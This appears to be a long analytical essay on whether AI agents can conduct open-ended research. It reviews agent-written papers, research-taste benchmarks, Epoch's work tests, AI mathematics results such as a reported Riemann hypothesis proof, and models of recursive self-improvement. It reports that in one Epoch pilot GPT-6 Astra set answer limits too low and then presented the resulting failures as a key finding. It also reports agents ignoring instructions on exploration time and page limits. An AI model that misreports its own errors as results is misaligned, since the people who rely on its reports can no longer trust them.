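One of these papers, co-written by David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, was about whether people can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its parameters directly. The other, co-written by Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, was about a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data, and how to detect that it has become less accurate on new data before anyone knows the correct answers. Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness, and had six days, $3,000 for model calls and separate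 credit for GPUs.

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Before the runs, nine of 11 colleagues had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

Even so, Africa gave the paper on personality traits 2 out of 6, a rejection, and Nguyen gave the other 1 out of 6, a strong rejection. The logs show five recurring failures:

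- The agents gave up on good ideas too early. Their first hypotheses resembled the human authors' own, but they rejected them after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five.
- They responded to criticism with caveats. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds, and the agents mostly narrowed their claims.
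- They didn't start again when an approach failed. After its early detectors failed, the agent working on Nguyen's question argued that no detector based on the model's internal workings could do better than existing methods. Nguyen called this a "'proof by example' fallacy".
- They managed their resources badly, leaving more than half of the money for model calls unspent.
- They lost track of their instructions. Both papers exceeded the page limit, and both agents ignored the rules on how long to explore.

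The AI reviewer raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, which suggests that models may recognize poor research more easily than they can improve it. If so, companies could use AI reviewers to train better research agents. But the AI reviewer rejected every draft, so it might reject any paper. A fair test would have to include some good papers.

A reader of *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) objected that failures such as bad budgeting may come from the harness and not the model. The team had rerun Nguyen's question with a different model and harness, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. That agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending all $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It improved on the first agent by finding a real dataset, but its experiments were again too small and it contributed nothing new. The harness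 therefore doesn't seem to be the main cause, although the team spent less time adapting the second one.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approach. Africa remarked in one review that the agent's work "basically misses the point of our paper", but said this comment wouldn't go into a real review. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for their position in the debate on self-improving AI. The team published both reviews so that others could check its interpretation of them, but released detailed logs for only one project because the human paper from the other project wasn't public yet.

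A larger gap is that no person tried to answer the same questions in six days; the human authors had spent months. The rejections show that the agents fell well short of a conference paper, but a researcher given six days might have too. The unspent money and the early decisions suggest that more time wouldn't have helped these agents much. The task also required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure, which may have pushed them toward writing up negative results.

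### TasteVal

Researchers often use the term "research taste" for the judgment that these agents lacked. *TastyBench* (December 2025), an early attempt to measure taste, defines it as the intuitions and good judgment that guide a researcher's decisions. Jaffe and Sherburn divide it into choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. Their test, TasteVal, covers the last two.

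Contestants describe each experiment in words, and the same coding agent, Opus 4.8, always carries it out. AI monitors block descriptions that contain code or leave research decisions to the coding agent. They also block reports that offer advice. This prevents a contestant from winning through better programming. The 24 human experts worked under the same rules, with at least two on each of the eight tasks. They spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about their field beforehand, and couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

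Jaffe and Sherburn measure compute efficiency by dividing the GPU-hours the best expert needed to reach a score by the GPU-hours the model needed to reach the same score. Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, meaning it typically matched the expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. They also compare final scores on a scale where a simple starting solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1.

| Model | Compute efficiency | Final score |
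|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

Recent progress looks much faster when measured by compute efficiency than by final scores. The compute efficiency of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Final scores have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no statistically significant break in the trend (p = 0.12).

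Both trends can be right because progress on a task slows over time. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that needs 40 hours to reach 0.9 is half as efficient as the expert. If a later model reaches 1.0 in 20 hours and 1.1 in 40, it is twice as efficient. Efficiency has quadrupled between the two models, but the score after 40 hours has risen by only 22%.

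The table shows a similar pattern. The final score rose about as much from GPT-4 to GPT-5 (2.4-fold) as from GPT-5 to Opus 5.5 (2.2-fold), but efficiency rose fourfold in the first step and 19-fold in the second. Part of the recent acceleration therefore probably comes from models reaching the level where a slightly better score saves many hours of computing. The saving is still real and valuable to a laboratory that is short of chips.

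Final scores matter more than compute efficiency in judging whether agents find only easy gains, because they are closer to measuring how far an agent can get than how fast it progresses. Even so, 40 hours is too short to establish an agent's limit. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut every run off at five hours, scores doubled every 10.5 months instead of 14.6. Newer models thus seem to lead by more early in a run than at the end, as they would if their speed had improved more than their limit, but the difference is well within the margin of error. Newer models also seem to keep improving their results for longer. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs improved after the first 30 hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's.

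### Whether TasteVal measures taste

One objection is that TasteVal measures optimization, not taste, because its tasks come with a clear score and a problem that someone else chose. Jaffe and Sherburn accept much of this. They call what they measure "experimental taste," acknowledge that it leaves out the choice of problems, and attribute progress so far to shallow and moderate changes.

They also had Fable 5 search the literature and classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. None contained an invented component. Most of the less efficient runs used standard recipes with adjusted settings, while most of the others combined several published methods. About 1,600 more experiments from the best runs contained no inventions either.

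But the human experts didn't invent anything in their final submissions. Of these, 72% combined published methods, 20% used adjusted recipes and 8% changed a published method. Opus 5.5 therefore beat people at work in which neither side needed a deep idea. The result is weak evidence of who would do better when a problem requires one.

Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and all the scores on four of the tasks to find out how much the models depended on a clear score. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks. The comparison with the experts also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts had worked with visible scores. Without scores, the models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data similar to what it predicted the hidden test would contain.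 Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly.

The experts still had some better habits. The strongest began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. This probably does little harm on TasteVal, where Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately kept the noise low, but it would do more harm on a task like the NanoGPT speedrun.

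A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't have to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 past experiments. The simplest baseline is to guess that each experiment will score the same as the one before. The best models have closed about half the gap between the baseline's error and the smallest error that random noise allows. On the current trend, models won't close 90% of the gap until about October 2030. Better predictions therefore probably don't explain the sudden rise in efficiency.

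More thinking may help somewhat. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments, it wrote down predictions and decided in advance when to stop a failing run. It cost 53% more and was about 1.4 times as efficient, but the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, so efficiency may not have improved.

### Choosing between proposals

A researcher also has to judge ideas before there are any results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

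At first the researchers agreed with one another on 53% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only judgments that a researcher was strongly confident in after the discussion, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. On the 92 remaining pairs, they estimate that other researchers agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Fable 5 agreed with it 60% of the time.

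Fable 5's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, which puts it clearly behind the researchers but only just ahead of chance. Random guessing would do at least as well about once in 26 attempts, and Fable 5 was the best of many models, so luck may have contributed. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to 50%. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it.

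The 77% applies to cases that Baig and colleagues selected for being clear, so it overstates how well people agree about proposals in general. The labels also record what researchers prefer, and a project they all like may still fail. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its authors pointed out that it is easier to build tests of taste for research that is easy to verify than for research that is hard to verify. TasteVal covers research that is easy to verify.

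*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature of four research areas as of 2025 and compared their more than 90,000 proposals with researchers' papers from 2026. The proposals covered the same tasks and general methods as the papers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI ones lower, especially on chance of success. They gave the lowest ratings to AI ideas that appeared in no human paper, so those ideas probably weren't opportunities people had overlooked.

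In political science, models seem weaker at choosing questions than at designing studies. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. This is compatible with the *IdeaTaste* result because the tests set different standards. *IdeaTaste* tests whether a model works on the same topics as everyone else, while Hall and Myers test whether it can choose a better question than an outstanding scholar. Designing a political science study may also depend more on established methods than inventing a machine-learning technique does.

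### Real tasks at a research organization

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. The October 2026 version of the test gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders checked each result against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to AI.

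The leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements. The models suggested promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

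In November Epoch published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). It reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for using AI reviewers to train AI researchers.

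The lack of passes is partly due to how Epoch chooses its tasks. It dropped a basic charting task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the rest will always make AI look unready. The average score and the kinds of mistakes are therefore more informative than the number of passes.

Another Epoch test, InnovationEval, requires a new idea but still has a clear score. Agents had to find a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved at most 15% of the human technique's gains, after using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time on experiments. Epoch compared the agents with only one human paper, which had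 already succeeded when Epoch chose it.

### Why the same model passes one test and fails another

The tests cover different parts of research.

| Test | What people supplied | What the AI had to do | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow evaluations | A question | Everything from the first hypothesis to the finished paper | A conference paper |
| TasteVal | A problem, data and a score | Design experiments and interpret results | The best expert on the same computing budget |
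| TASTE | Two proposals | Choose the better one | Researchers' preferences |
| IdeaTaste | A field's literature | Propose projects | Papers published the following year |
| InnovationEval | A problem and a score | Find a new method | One successful human method |
| Epoch's work tasks | An assignment | Complete it | What Epoch expects of employees |

Differences between models don't explain the conflicting results. Opus 4.8 roughly matched the best experts' final scores on TasteVal, yet it wrote both of the papers the shadow reviewers rejected. Opus 5.0 was slightly more compute-efficient than the experts on TasteVal but did little better than chance at choosing between proposals.

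Part of the explanation is that TasteVal provides a score. Hiding it roughly halved the models' efficiency, but the failures in the shadow evaluations were much worse. The need for a new idea seems to matter at least as much. Agents could do well on TasteVal by combining published methods. In InnovationEval they had a score but needed a new method, and they did badly. In the shadow evaluations they had no score and also needed something new. These comparisons are loose, since each test used different tasks and standards, but they suggest that giving agents better ways to measure their progress wouldn't be enough.

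The gap between TasteVal and TASTE probably has more to do with feedback. On TasteVal, a model can start with a mediocre idea, see the result and try something else. On TASTE, it has to judge a plan before anyone has tried it. This weakness matters more when experiments are slow or need a lot of compute. Suppose a good researcher can narrow ten ideas down to the best two, while an agent has to test all ten. If each test takes an hour, the agent loses eight hours, which it can make up by working through the night. If each test takes a week on a large cluster, it loses eight weeks. TasteVal's tasks run on a single GPU and usually take less than ten minutes to score. Pretraining a large model is closer to the second case, which fits Cunningham and Shetty's guess that agents can find relatively few improvements there.

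## Mathematics as a test of whether agents' reach grows

Mathematics is close to the opposite of pretraining, because a computer can check a finished proof for very little money and luck doesn't affect the result. People have also kept lists of open problems for decades, so we can see which ones AI had solved by a given date, using problems chosen before any AI tried them. In January 2026, the best that a model had done alone was to answer an obscure question about divisibility. By the end of November, a mathematician working with Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

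### From lost solutions to a disproof

The first successes came mostly from literature searches. In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about an Erdős problem that looked too easy to be open, and it found a published solution. By early 2026 AI tools had helped move about 100 of the problems to the solved column, mostly in this way, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* In at least two cases, a model had produced a new proof with little human help.

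Problem 728, which asks when certain numbers divide others, was an early example. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got a solution from GPT-5.2 Pro by January 4, 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that the model made little headway when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to present problems as easier than they were. Ten days earlier they had announced a solution to another problem, then learned that Erdős had solved it himself in 1977.

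The mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that the open problems AI had solved by then were about as hard as contest problems, which a strong student might solve in a couple of hours. He thought that models had not yet solved anything that required creativity, and that they were weak in number theory.

The unit-distance problem was much harder. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. Most mathematicians believed this. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found a counterexample, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation". After the model found the counterexample, nine mathematicians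 commented on the proof and streamlined it, others improved the result within weeks, and a group of four used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. The idea would probably rate as deep on METR's scale for the speedrun, because it applies methods from another field in a non-obvious way and others quickly built on it.

On August 1, OpenAI announced ten more results by an unreleased model called Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) describes each as solving a long-standing problem or making substantial progress on one. The results range from geometry and group theory to quantum complexity, and three solve Erdős problems.

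### Ten thousand agents, then one prompt

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven $1 million Millennium Prize problems is to determine whether, under these equations, a smoothly driven fluid can develop a point where its speed becomes infinite. On September 8 OpenAI announced a proof that it can. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours at a cost of several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Their combined working time was about a century.

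Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years learning to build such solutions from an infinite series of layers, but their method needed an irregular outside force. The agents found a way to use a smooth one. OpenAI had started after hearing a rumor that two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had solved a Millennium problem with the help of AI. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had adopted his and Alpöge's method. In Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denies using their prompts or proofs. Whoever is right, the central strategy came from people, so the result is better evidence of the agents' stamina and technical skill than of their originality.

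The next release needed far less effort per problem. On October 6, OpenAI published 372 groups of results after giving a model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026)). *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. For most of these results, people did little beyond choosing the problems.

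One of the results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture is roughly that some problems with many constraints remain extremely hard even if a poor approximate solution is acceptable. Specialists had tried hard to prove it. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer, a leading expert, heard rumors of the AI proof in September, and that three researchers then rushed to publish a milestone result of their own. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the first impressions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for many years. She said that the AI's proof relies on a "completely new bizarre code" unlike those specialists had been using, and that the paper is so badly written that she needed an AI's help to read it.

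Another result, L = BPL, means that an algorithm with very little memory gains nothing from random choices. Aaronson writes that a whole subcommunity had worked on this problem and that nobody seriously doubted the answer. A day after the release, hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs, so it was too early to tell how original the L = BPL proof was.

Other solutions put known ideas to new uses. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognizes one of his favorite tricks in the solutions to two almost unrelated problems and calls both solutions "deeply creative". In METR's terms, the trick would count as adapted.

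Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27%. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Only 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) repeats OpenAI's warning that some of the results without a complete Lean proof "could have issues".

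### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. It says that the zeros that matter, all of which lie in a vertical strip, sit exactly on the strip's center line. Generations of mathematicians had worked on it before AI systems reached a proof in stages.

In August an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and failed. In the process it raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). In October OpenAI's model proved that the outer quarter of the strip, an eighth on each side, contains no zeros. Before that, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a region whose width shrinks toward zero. Then on November 20 Alpöge, who works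 at Anthropic, announced a full proof found with Claude.

Alpöge played a much larger part in this than people did in most of the October results. According to an account quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting, and steered the search toward a similar situation for the real problem. Near the end, Claude "far outpaced" Alpöge and proposed a key step that Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. The argument descends from one that Sergei Stepanov devised for a related problem. Alpöge's timeline begins with a construction of that type in OpenAI's October release and ends less than six weeks later, on November 16.

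The proof is correct. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked all 175,187 files, about 17 million lines of Lean, within a day of the announcement and found no errors. The proof's depth will take longer to judge. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, writes that the proof is too long and too rough to say yet whether its ideas will help elsewhere. A person may also have been close without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft of a different proof, which mathematicians are still working through.

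### Whether each model clears a layer and stops

In March, Tao compared models to machines that clear every wall up to a certain height and then stall. If that height were fixed, models should solve a smaller share of the remaining problems each time someone tried them on a long list. In the published sweeps, that share has grown. The August figure is only a rumor, which the mathematics blogger Persiflage (2026) repeated in *OpenAI, updated* and found plausible.

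| Sweep in 2026 | Problems tried | New solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January | 700 Erdős problems | 4 | 0.6% |
| Google DeepMind, May | 353 Erdős problems | 9 | 2.5% |
| OpenAI, August | About 500 | 10 | 2% |
| OpenAI, October | About 4,000 | 372, of which about 234 complete | 9%, or 6% complete |

The lists differ, so the exact shares mean little. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a 45% success rate, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on which problems a company picks. But the October problems were much harder than the ones models solved in January, so models can clearly solve harder problems than they could then.

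The time between landmarks didn't grow either. It took 136 days to get from problem 728 to the unit-distance problem and another 73 to reach Astra's ten results. Navier–Stokes, the October release and the Riemann hypothesis then followed at intervals of 38, 28 and 45 days. Few people expected this pace. Mowshowitz reports that a week before the Riemann proof, forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected one around 2035. According to Williams, Tao had recently speculated that a proof with AI's help might come in 2050.

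Tao was right that progress would come in batches as new models arrived, but the batches were far bigger than the "few more" hard problems he expected from the next advance. It is harder to tell whether each model stalls after its batch, because a stronger one usually appears within weeks. The only case that comes close to a test is an internal model that OpenAI apparently used for both Navier–Stokes and the October release. It solved hundreds of problems with about three hours of thinking each, but OpenAI says the model's result on the Riemann strip did not come from the standard procedure. Leech and colleagues infer that this result took far more computing. If so, the extra computing took the model beyond what it could do in three hours, at least on Navier–Stokes and the Riemann strip.

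A direct test would give the same model ten times the budget on the 3,600 or so problems it failed to solve. If it solved almost none, then few of those problems were only slightly harder than the ones it solved in October. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes the complementary test, which holds the budget fixed and changes the model. Epoch gives each new flagship model four attempts at each problem on a fixed list of open problems, with a million tokens of output per attempt.

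Tao also thought that models could not get partway up a wall, hold on and continue from there, and this part of his comparison has held up less well. The work on the Riemann hypothesis looks much like such a climb, since Claude's failed attempt still produced a better bound, and Alpöge's proof grew out of an AI result published six weeks earlier. But a person helped to keep and build on that partial progress. Between August and November, Anthropic probably improved the model, Alpöge supplied direction and OpenAI published a useful ingredient. Nobody has separated the effects of the three, so we can't tell from the proof what Claude would have achieved alone.

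The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that it is no longer reasonable to suspect that AI is solving famous problems that merely happen to suit it. He accepts that the suspicion was reasonable about the earlier results, but says that for decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the warning sign for dangerously advanced AI. This is a good argument against the idea that agents can reach only obscure or neglected problems, but it is weaker evidence of how many hard problems they can reach.

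### What AI has left open

Most problems that agents try remain open afterwards, including nine-tenths of the October list. After Astra's results, Quanta counted 652 Erdős problems open and 565 solved. Yam News reported in late November that three of the seven Millennium problems (P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture) and half of another, the Yang–Mills problem, were still unsolved.

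Some of the new records also look like easy gains. An elliptic curve is a type of equation, and its rank measures how rich its set of rational solutions is. Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted searches had raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32 since August. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, and the deeper question of whether ranks have any limit is still open. These records came in the same months as the Unique Games and Riemann proofs, so AI can extend its reach and still collect easy gains. Most of the results may still be easier ones. Leech and colleagues count at least three October results, about 1% of the total, as important enough for a Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics.

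By September, Tao was worried that good open problems may become scarce. The day after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Willison (2026) quoted him as saying that they are "now being mined in a non-renewable fashion." Tao added that even a rumor that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it before the original project has time to develop. Mathematicians may therefore stop sharing promising directions, which would do lasting damage to the field.

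Fruitful problems take work to find, since someone has to notice a question that is neither trivial nor hopeless and that leads to further mathematics. People posed all the questions that the landmark results of 2026 answered, so those results are no evidence that AI can replenish the supply of such problems. Solutions may help to replenish it, as when the unit-distance proof led to progress on another Erdős conjecture. But AI can also discourage mathematicians. Noam Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta that he has stopped trying because AI has taken away the point.

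### Why AI research may be different

Mathematicians can afford to use an agent that fails nine times out of ten. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each October result cost $100 to $1,000. If every failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, all 4,000 problems together cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. That is still cheap for an open problem, and a computer can sort the successes from the failures where a Lean proof exists.

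Sorting good ideas from bad is harder in AI research than in mathematics. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 ideas, of which one is good. If the ideas are proofs, Lean rejects the other 999. If they are changes to a training method, and the agent tests each at the 1% significance level, about ten useless ones will pass along with the good one. Finding the good one among these 11 is easy when a run costs a few dollars. But if each trial uses a large model and costs $100,000, retesting all 11 just once costs $1.1 million. An idea that helps only large models would probably have failed a first round run on small ones.

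Experiments also limit how much a company gains by adding agents. The 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes needed computing power only to think and to check their work. If each had been running NanoGPT speedrun experiments on eight GPUs, they would have needed 80,000 GPUs for the experiments alone.

A mathematical result can also be a great achievement without improving any real program. One of the October papers shows how to multiply very large numbers in fewer than n log n steps, a barrier that Aaronson says had stood since the 1960s. The new method replaces log n with log n raised to a power of about 0.9999999999999. Even for numbers with a billion digits, that saves far less than one part in a billion of the steps, before counting any overhead, so it wouldn't help a researcher train a model faster.

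Skill at proving theorems evidently doesn't guarantee skill at designing an experiment. The clearest warning is that two months after OpenAI announced its ten advances, GPT-6 Astra, apparently the released version of the model behind them, botched a simple pilot experiment in Epoch's test of real work.

Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to carry over to "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Williams is less sure and thinks this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding. If agents' reach grows rapidly in mathematics, that growth is most likely to carry over to work such as speeding up GPU routines, where an agent can check a result in seconds, and least likely to carry over to pretraining, where tests take much more time and compute.

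## Whether repeated easy gains can sustain themselves

Easy gains could lead to more than a one-time jump if developers can use them to build better agents. An agent that makes training cheaper helps its developer train a stronger model, which may find improvements that the first agent couldn't. No agent in this sequence needs a deep idea. Cunningham and Shetty extend their apple-picking model to this case in the last part of their paper. They have the robot eat the apples it picks and grow taller, and consider whether each meal lets it reach a bigger one.

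### When each step is larger than the last

Time in this version runs in generations of AI models. In each generation, agents find every improvement within their reach, on the assumption that a company keeps paying for agent work until the returns are poor. Reach is now a height, λ, and people can reach a height of 1. The next generation's height depends on all the progress made so far:

λ(next) = b × (a − a₀)

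Here a is total progress, measured as the share of improvements found, a₀ is the progress needed before anyone can build a useful agent, and b is how much reach rises per unit of progress.

Suppose that agents work alone and that the newest ones reach slightly higher than the last, by an amount Δλ. If f is the density of improvements at that height, they find f × Δλ new ones. Those raise the next generation by b × f × Δλ. Dividing by Δλ gives the ratio of one rise to the one before:

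next rise / this rise = f × b

Each step is larger than the last if f × b is above 1. For the process to sustain itself, enough improvements must lie just above the current reach, and they must help the next model enough.

The table starts from a first rise of 0.05.

| Generation | Rise if f × b = 0.8 | Total | Rise if f × b = 1.2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
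| 2 | 0.040 | 0.090 | 0.060 | 0.110 |
| 3 | 0.032 | 0.122 | 0.072 | 0.182 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.168 | 0.104 | 0.372 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.223 | 0.258 | 1.298 |

With a product of 0.8, the total approaches a limit of 0.05 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.25, so agents that began at a height of 0.3 would never get past 0.55. With a product of 1.2, the same agents would pass people in the eighth generation.

The product can change, because improvements may be dense at one height and sparse at another. If it is 1.2 for the first three rises and then drops to 0.5, all later rises together add only 0.072. The total is about 0.25, the same as in the case where gains shrank from the start. A few generations of growing gains therefore don't show that the growth will last.

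The condition is stricter if people have already found some of the improvements beyond the agents' current reach. If they have found a share h of them, only the remaining 1 − h are new when a more capable agent reaches them, so f × b × (1 − h) has to exceed 1. For example, if people have already found a quarter, an f × b of 1.2 falls to 0.9, which is below the threshold.

A product below 1 can still speed up progress while people keep working. Suppose people's discoveries raise the agents' reach by 0.01 each generation and the product is 0.8. The total rise settles at 0.05 per generation, since 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.05. Progress is then five times as fast as it would be without the feedback, but it won't last if people stop making discoveries. By the same arithmetic, a steady 1.7-fold speed-up needs a product of only about 0.41.

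Progress per year can accelerate even when the product is below 1. If each generation takes three-quarters as long as the one before and the product is 0.8, the rise per month grows by about 7% with each generation. The total rise still can't exceed 0.25.

Nobody has measured f or b. Cunningham and Shetty call this version a proof of concept and suggest a more practical form of the condition based on METR's time horizon, the length of task that agents can complete. In that form, growth is explosive if each doubling of the time horizon lets agents more than double the next generation's time horizon. Lambert's frictions (narrow targets, redundant agents and competition for resources) would mostly lower b, because less of each gain would go into making a better agent.

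### If AI replaced the researchers

Eth and Davidson ask what happens once AI can do all the work of an AI company's researchers. They hold the supply of chips fixed to see whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating. A company with such a system could soon run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would speed up at once. Whether it then kept speeding up would depend on the returns parameter r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort.

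The threshold follows from the Jones equation. With fixed chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many copies of the AI researcher, so effort R is proportional to A. Substituting A for R gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(γ − β)

The growth rate rises with A if γ is larger than β, that is, if r = γ/β is above 1. Each doubling of A then takes 2^(β − γ) times as long as the one before.

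Suppose the first doubling takes six months and γ is 1. With the estimate for computer vision, an r of 1.44, the next two doublings take about 4.9 and 3.9 months, and the whole infinite series of doublings would take about 31 months. With the estimate for the chess program Stockfish, an r of 0.83, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, so efficiency keeps growing but the explosion doesn't happen.

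Eth and Davidson, who estimate that r is above 1, think the first systems able to automate AI research could lead to dramatically better ones within months.

This condition differs from the one in the apple-picking model. Cunningham and Shetty point out that models like Eth and Davidson's start from AI that already matches people, while in another common type AI only speeds up human researchers. Neither type describes agents that work alone but can't find every improvement. If r is above 1 but few improvements are just beyond the reach of today's agents, the agents may stall before they can replace any human researchers. If there are many such improvements but r is below 1, agents may reach the human level quickly and then slow down.

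### Whether thinking can replace computing

Eth and Davidson's calculation counts only researchers, but ideas also have to be tested. Greenblatt has used a model in which software progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × research computing^0.45

With computing fixed, a 100-fold increase in labor makes progress about 13 times as fast. The threshold for an explosion also rises, because only 0.55 of the feedback remains. r must now exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, so the estimate for computer vision no longer meets the threshold.

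Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms allow more experiments on the same chips. If each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of useful experiments, the other 0.45 comes back and the threshold returns to 1. They also argue that more efficient training could shorten the months it takes to train each new model.

Greenblatt's formula assumes that a company can replace computing with labor to a particular degree, which Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate from data. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, more labor can make up for scarce computing without limit, but if it is below 1, the supply of computing sets a ceiling on progress. The table shows how much research speeds up when labor grows and computing doesn't, if the two start out equally important.

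| σ | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 4.6 times as fast | 36 times as fast |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

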